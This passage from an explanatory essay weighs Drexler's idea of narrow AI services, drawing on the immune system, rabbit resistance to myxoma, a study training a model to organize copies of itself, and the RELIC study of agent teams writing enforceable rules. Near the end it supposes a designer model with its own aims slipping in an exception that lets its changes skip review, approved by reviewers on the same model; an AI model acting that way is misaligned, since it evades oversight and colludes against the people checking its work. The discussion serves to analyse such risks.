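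Noticing trouble may also need less intelligence than fixing it. A simple count would have shown Kasper that customers hardly used the proximity mode, although nearly half of its machines had it from 1974 onwards. That could have prompted the company to look again, even though a count couldn't have explained why customers avoided the mode.

### A structure that nobody designed

Critics of Drexler often assume that a good arrangement needs an intelligent designer. During the argument about dividing problems, one commenter offered Wentworth the immune system as a counterexample. No immune cell understands anything, yet together the cells fight off a huge variety of infections, including ones the body has never met. The body makes billions of these cells a day to do dozens of different jobs, and because they share the same genes, they have few conflicts of interest.

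Wentworth replied that a crowd could also do impressive things if each person acted as a transistor and together they ran a powerful AI program, but that this would be useless for alignment. The program would supply the intelligence, and somebody would still have to make it safe.

The immune system's process for making antibodies evolved by natural selection. Each B cell, the type that makes antibodies, builds its receptor by joining inherited pieces of genes more or less at random. When a receptor fits an invader, the cell multiplies. Its descendants mutate rapidly, and the ones that fit better multiply more. Within a couple of weeks, the body has antibodies that no ancestor had and that nobody designed.

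Evolution supplied the immune system's pieces, the method of shuffling them, and the checks that remove many of the cells that would attack the body. It has been refining this system in jawed animals for roughly 500 million years. *Fruit of Preterition*, an essay on a personal blog, compares the system to a thermostat because it is powerful within limits but seems to have no will of its own. The essay attributes the immune system's success partly to the simplicity of the attackers. The system can still cause autoimmune disease, and some cancers evolve ways to escape it.

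This kind of adaptation can require many deaths, as it did among Australian rabbits. In 1950 scientists released the myxoma virus to control the rabbits, and at first it killed more than 99% of those it infected. The virologist Frank Fenner and his colleagues then tested successive generations of wild rabbits with one standard, somewhat milder strain. The share that died fell from about 90% to about 25% in seven years. Because the strain stayed the same, the rabbits must have become more resistant, and geneticists later found changes in many of their immune genes. The population adapted without any understanding of the disease, but hundreds of millions of rabbits died in the process.

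The immune system is therefore a counterexample to the claim that only general intelligence can design or repair a structure. Selection can do it too, if there are enough copies, a clear test of success and room for many failures. A hospital could not choose its procedures this way. The number of failures also depends on how the choices interact. An organization with 20 yes-or-no choices to make can settle them with 20 comparisons if each choice helps or harms independently, but it may have to try about a million combinations if only one works.

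The immune system also adapts only within one kind of work. It can respond to an unfamiliar virus, but it can't learn to digest food. So it is decent evidence that narrow parts can handle surprises within a domain, but weak evidence that they can take on any task.

### AI models that learn to organize

Trial and error takes far fewer resources for AI developers than for evolution, because a failed attempt at a puzzle uses only some computing time. Chi, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Agentic Organization*, used it to train a small language model to divide up its own work. One copy of the model, the organizer, decides which parts of a problem to give to other copies, the workers, and when. It can keep thinking while a worker does its part, then collect the answer later.

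To train the small model, the researchers first had GPT-4o, a stronger model, write examples of an organizer at work. GPT-4o tended to use the same one or two patterns, so they told it to follow randomly chosen ones instead. The small model learned the format from these examples, then repeatedly attempted number puzzles, with rewards for correct answers and for keeping several copies working at once.

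Each puzzle asked for four different ways to reach a target number by arithmetic. The trained organization found all four 89.0% of the time. The same base model, trained to work alone, did so 68.6% of the time with one attempt and 70.5% with two attempts combined by vote. Without the stage of reward-based trial and error, the organization scored zero. Without the examples, it reached only 64.8%, because it learned to hand over work but not to have both copies work at the same time. Trial and error was therefore essential, but the model found a much better organization this way after seeing examples from a more capable model.

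The researchers then gave the model small Sudoku puzzles without any further training. It solved 89.4%, compared with 84.2% for several attempts combined and 65.7% for a single attempt. Its way of organizing work thus carried over to a new task, though a similar one, since both tasks involve searching for numbers that satisfy fixed rules. The workers also learned during training, so better organization may not explain all of the gain. Chi and colleagues did not replace the workers with a different model, so it is unclear whether the organizer's skill depended on working with copies of itself.

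### Rules that outlast the members who wrote them

*RELIC* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) examines what happens when members change. In its system, also called Relic, teams of eight agents built and repaired software. When the same problem kept occurring, an agent could propose a rule. The rule needed at least two supporters and two approvers, although the system could supply missing approvals if a proposal had waited too long. An ordinary program then helped enforce the rule, for instance by blocking a change that lacked a required test. The agents could revise or retire rules.

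In one project, agents kept changing the parts of the code that other parts relied on, and the work didn't fit together. At step 12 of 336, an agent proposed that such changes need a review against the written specification and up-to-date test results. The team adopted the rule at step 21 and amended it twice. This team, which had Relic, accepted 118 pieces of code and merged 76 batches into the shared version. A team without Relic accepted 168 pieces on the same project but merged only two batches.

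The wider results were more modest. Across ten projects and three models, teams that could make rules fully met 19.8% of the groups of requirements, compared with 14.1% for otherwise similar teams that couldn't. The rule-making teams also used about 70% more tokens, but they were still ahead when the researchers compared the two kinds of team at equal cost, using two of the models.

Du and colleagues gave a fixed set of rules to new teams with no memory of earlier work, to find out whether rules still help after members change. The table shows how many tests of the software's behaviour these teams passed.

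| What the new team received | Tests passed |
|---|---|
| No rules | 25.4% |
| Rules to read | 34.6% |
| The same rules, also enforced by a program | 41.2% |

Reading the rules was associated with a gain of about nine points, and enforcement added between six and seven more, though its true benefit could be anywhere from under one point to over fifteen. It makes sense that enforcement would help, because an agent can forget a written rule or decide that it doesn't apply, while a program that checks for a second reviewer will check every time.

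The rules were simple. They required, for example, that somebody own each problem before anyone submitted work on it, that a second agent review each change, and that nobody rerun a failed test without changing the code. It may take general intelligence to see that a team needs such a rule, but it takes hardly any to enforce it. This structure therefore needs a more capable designer than operator.

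The new teams' results do not show that agents can design such rules entirely by themselves. Agents had proposed and approved the original rules, but the researchers chose which ones to pass on, removed parts that a program couldn't check and rewrote the rest. The researchers had also fixed the methods of approving and enforcing rules, and the formula for choosing each agent's next action. The new members were the same model with its memories erased, so the experiment tested the effect of losing experience, not ability. Giving the rules to a much weaker model would be more informative, as would freezing them while the project's requirements changed to see how long they remained useful.

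### When the designer is a general model

Drexler had hoped that people could get broad competence without depending on a general system that nobody can fully understand. General language models did much of the designing in both these experiments. Wherever a foundation model proposes the rules, the chain of designers ends, at least for now, with the kind of opaque system Drexler wanted to avoid.

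People may still be able to inspect what the designer produces. Relic's rules are text and checks outside the model, so a person can read, test and delete them. In the system that Chi and colleagues trained, the skill of dividing problems is inside the network. A person can read each request to a worker, but can't look up why the model divided the problem that way or how it would divide another.

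Ngo expected competition to favour this less transparent kind of organization, because systems that learned their own internal divisions were already beating ones that people had designed by hand. He also warned that calling the parts of a system "services" doesn't make it safer, just as calling each lobe of a dangerous person's brain a service wouldn't make that person less dangerous.

A readable rule can have effects that its readers miss. A designer with its own aims could propose a sensible-looking exception that lets its changes skip review. A reviewer who understands the work less well than the designer might approve it, and a reviewer running on the same model might share the designer's aims. In Relic, all the agents on each team ran on the same model.

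A clear advantage of limiting a general model to design is that the organization can keep working under the old rules while people check the new ones. The time they have for checking depends on how fast an unchanged structure loses competence. If the insurance office loses 2% of its remaining competence a month and its owner can accept a total loss of 10%, it needs a new design about every five months. If it loses 2% a day, it needs one about every five days, and the general model is then close to running the office.
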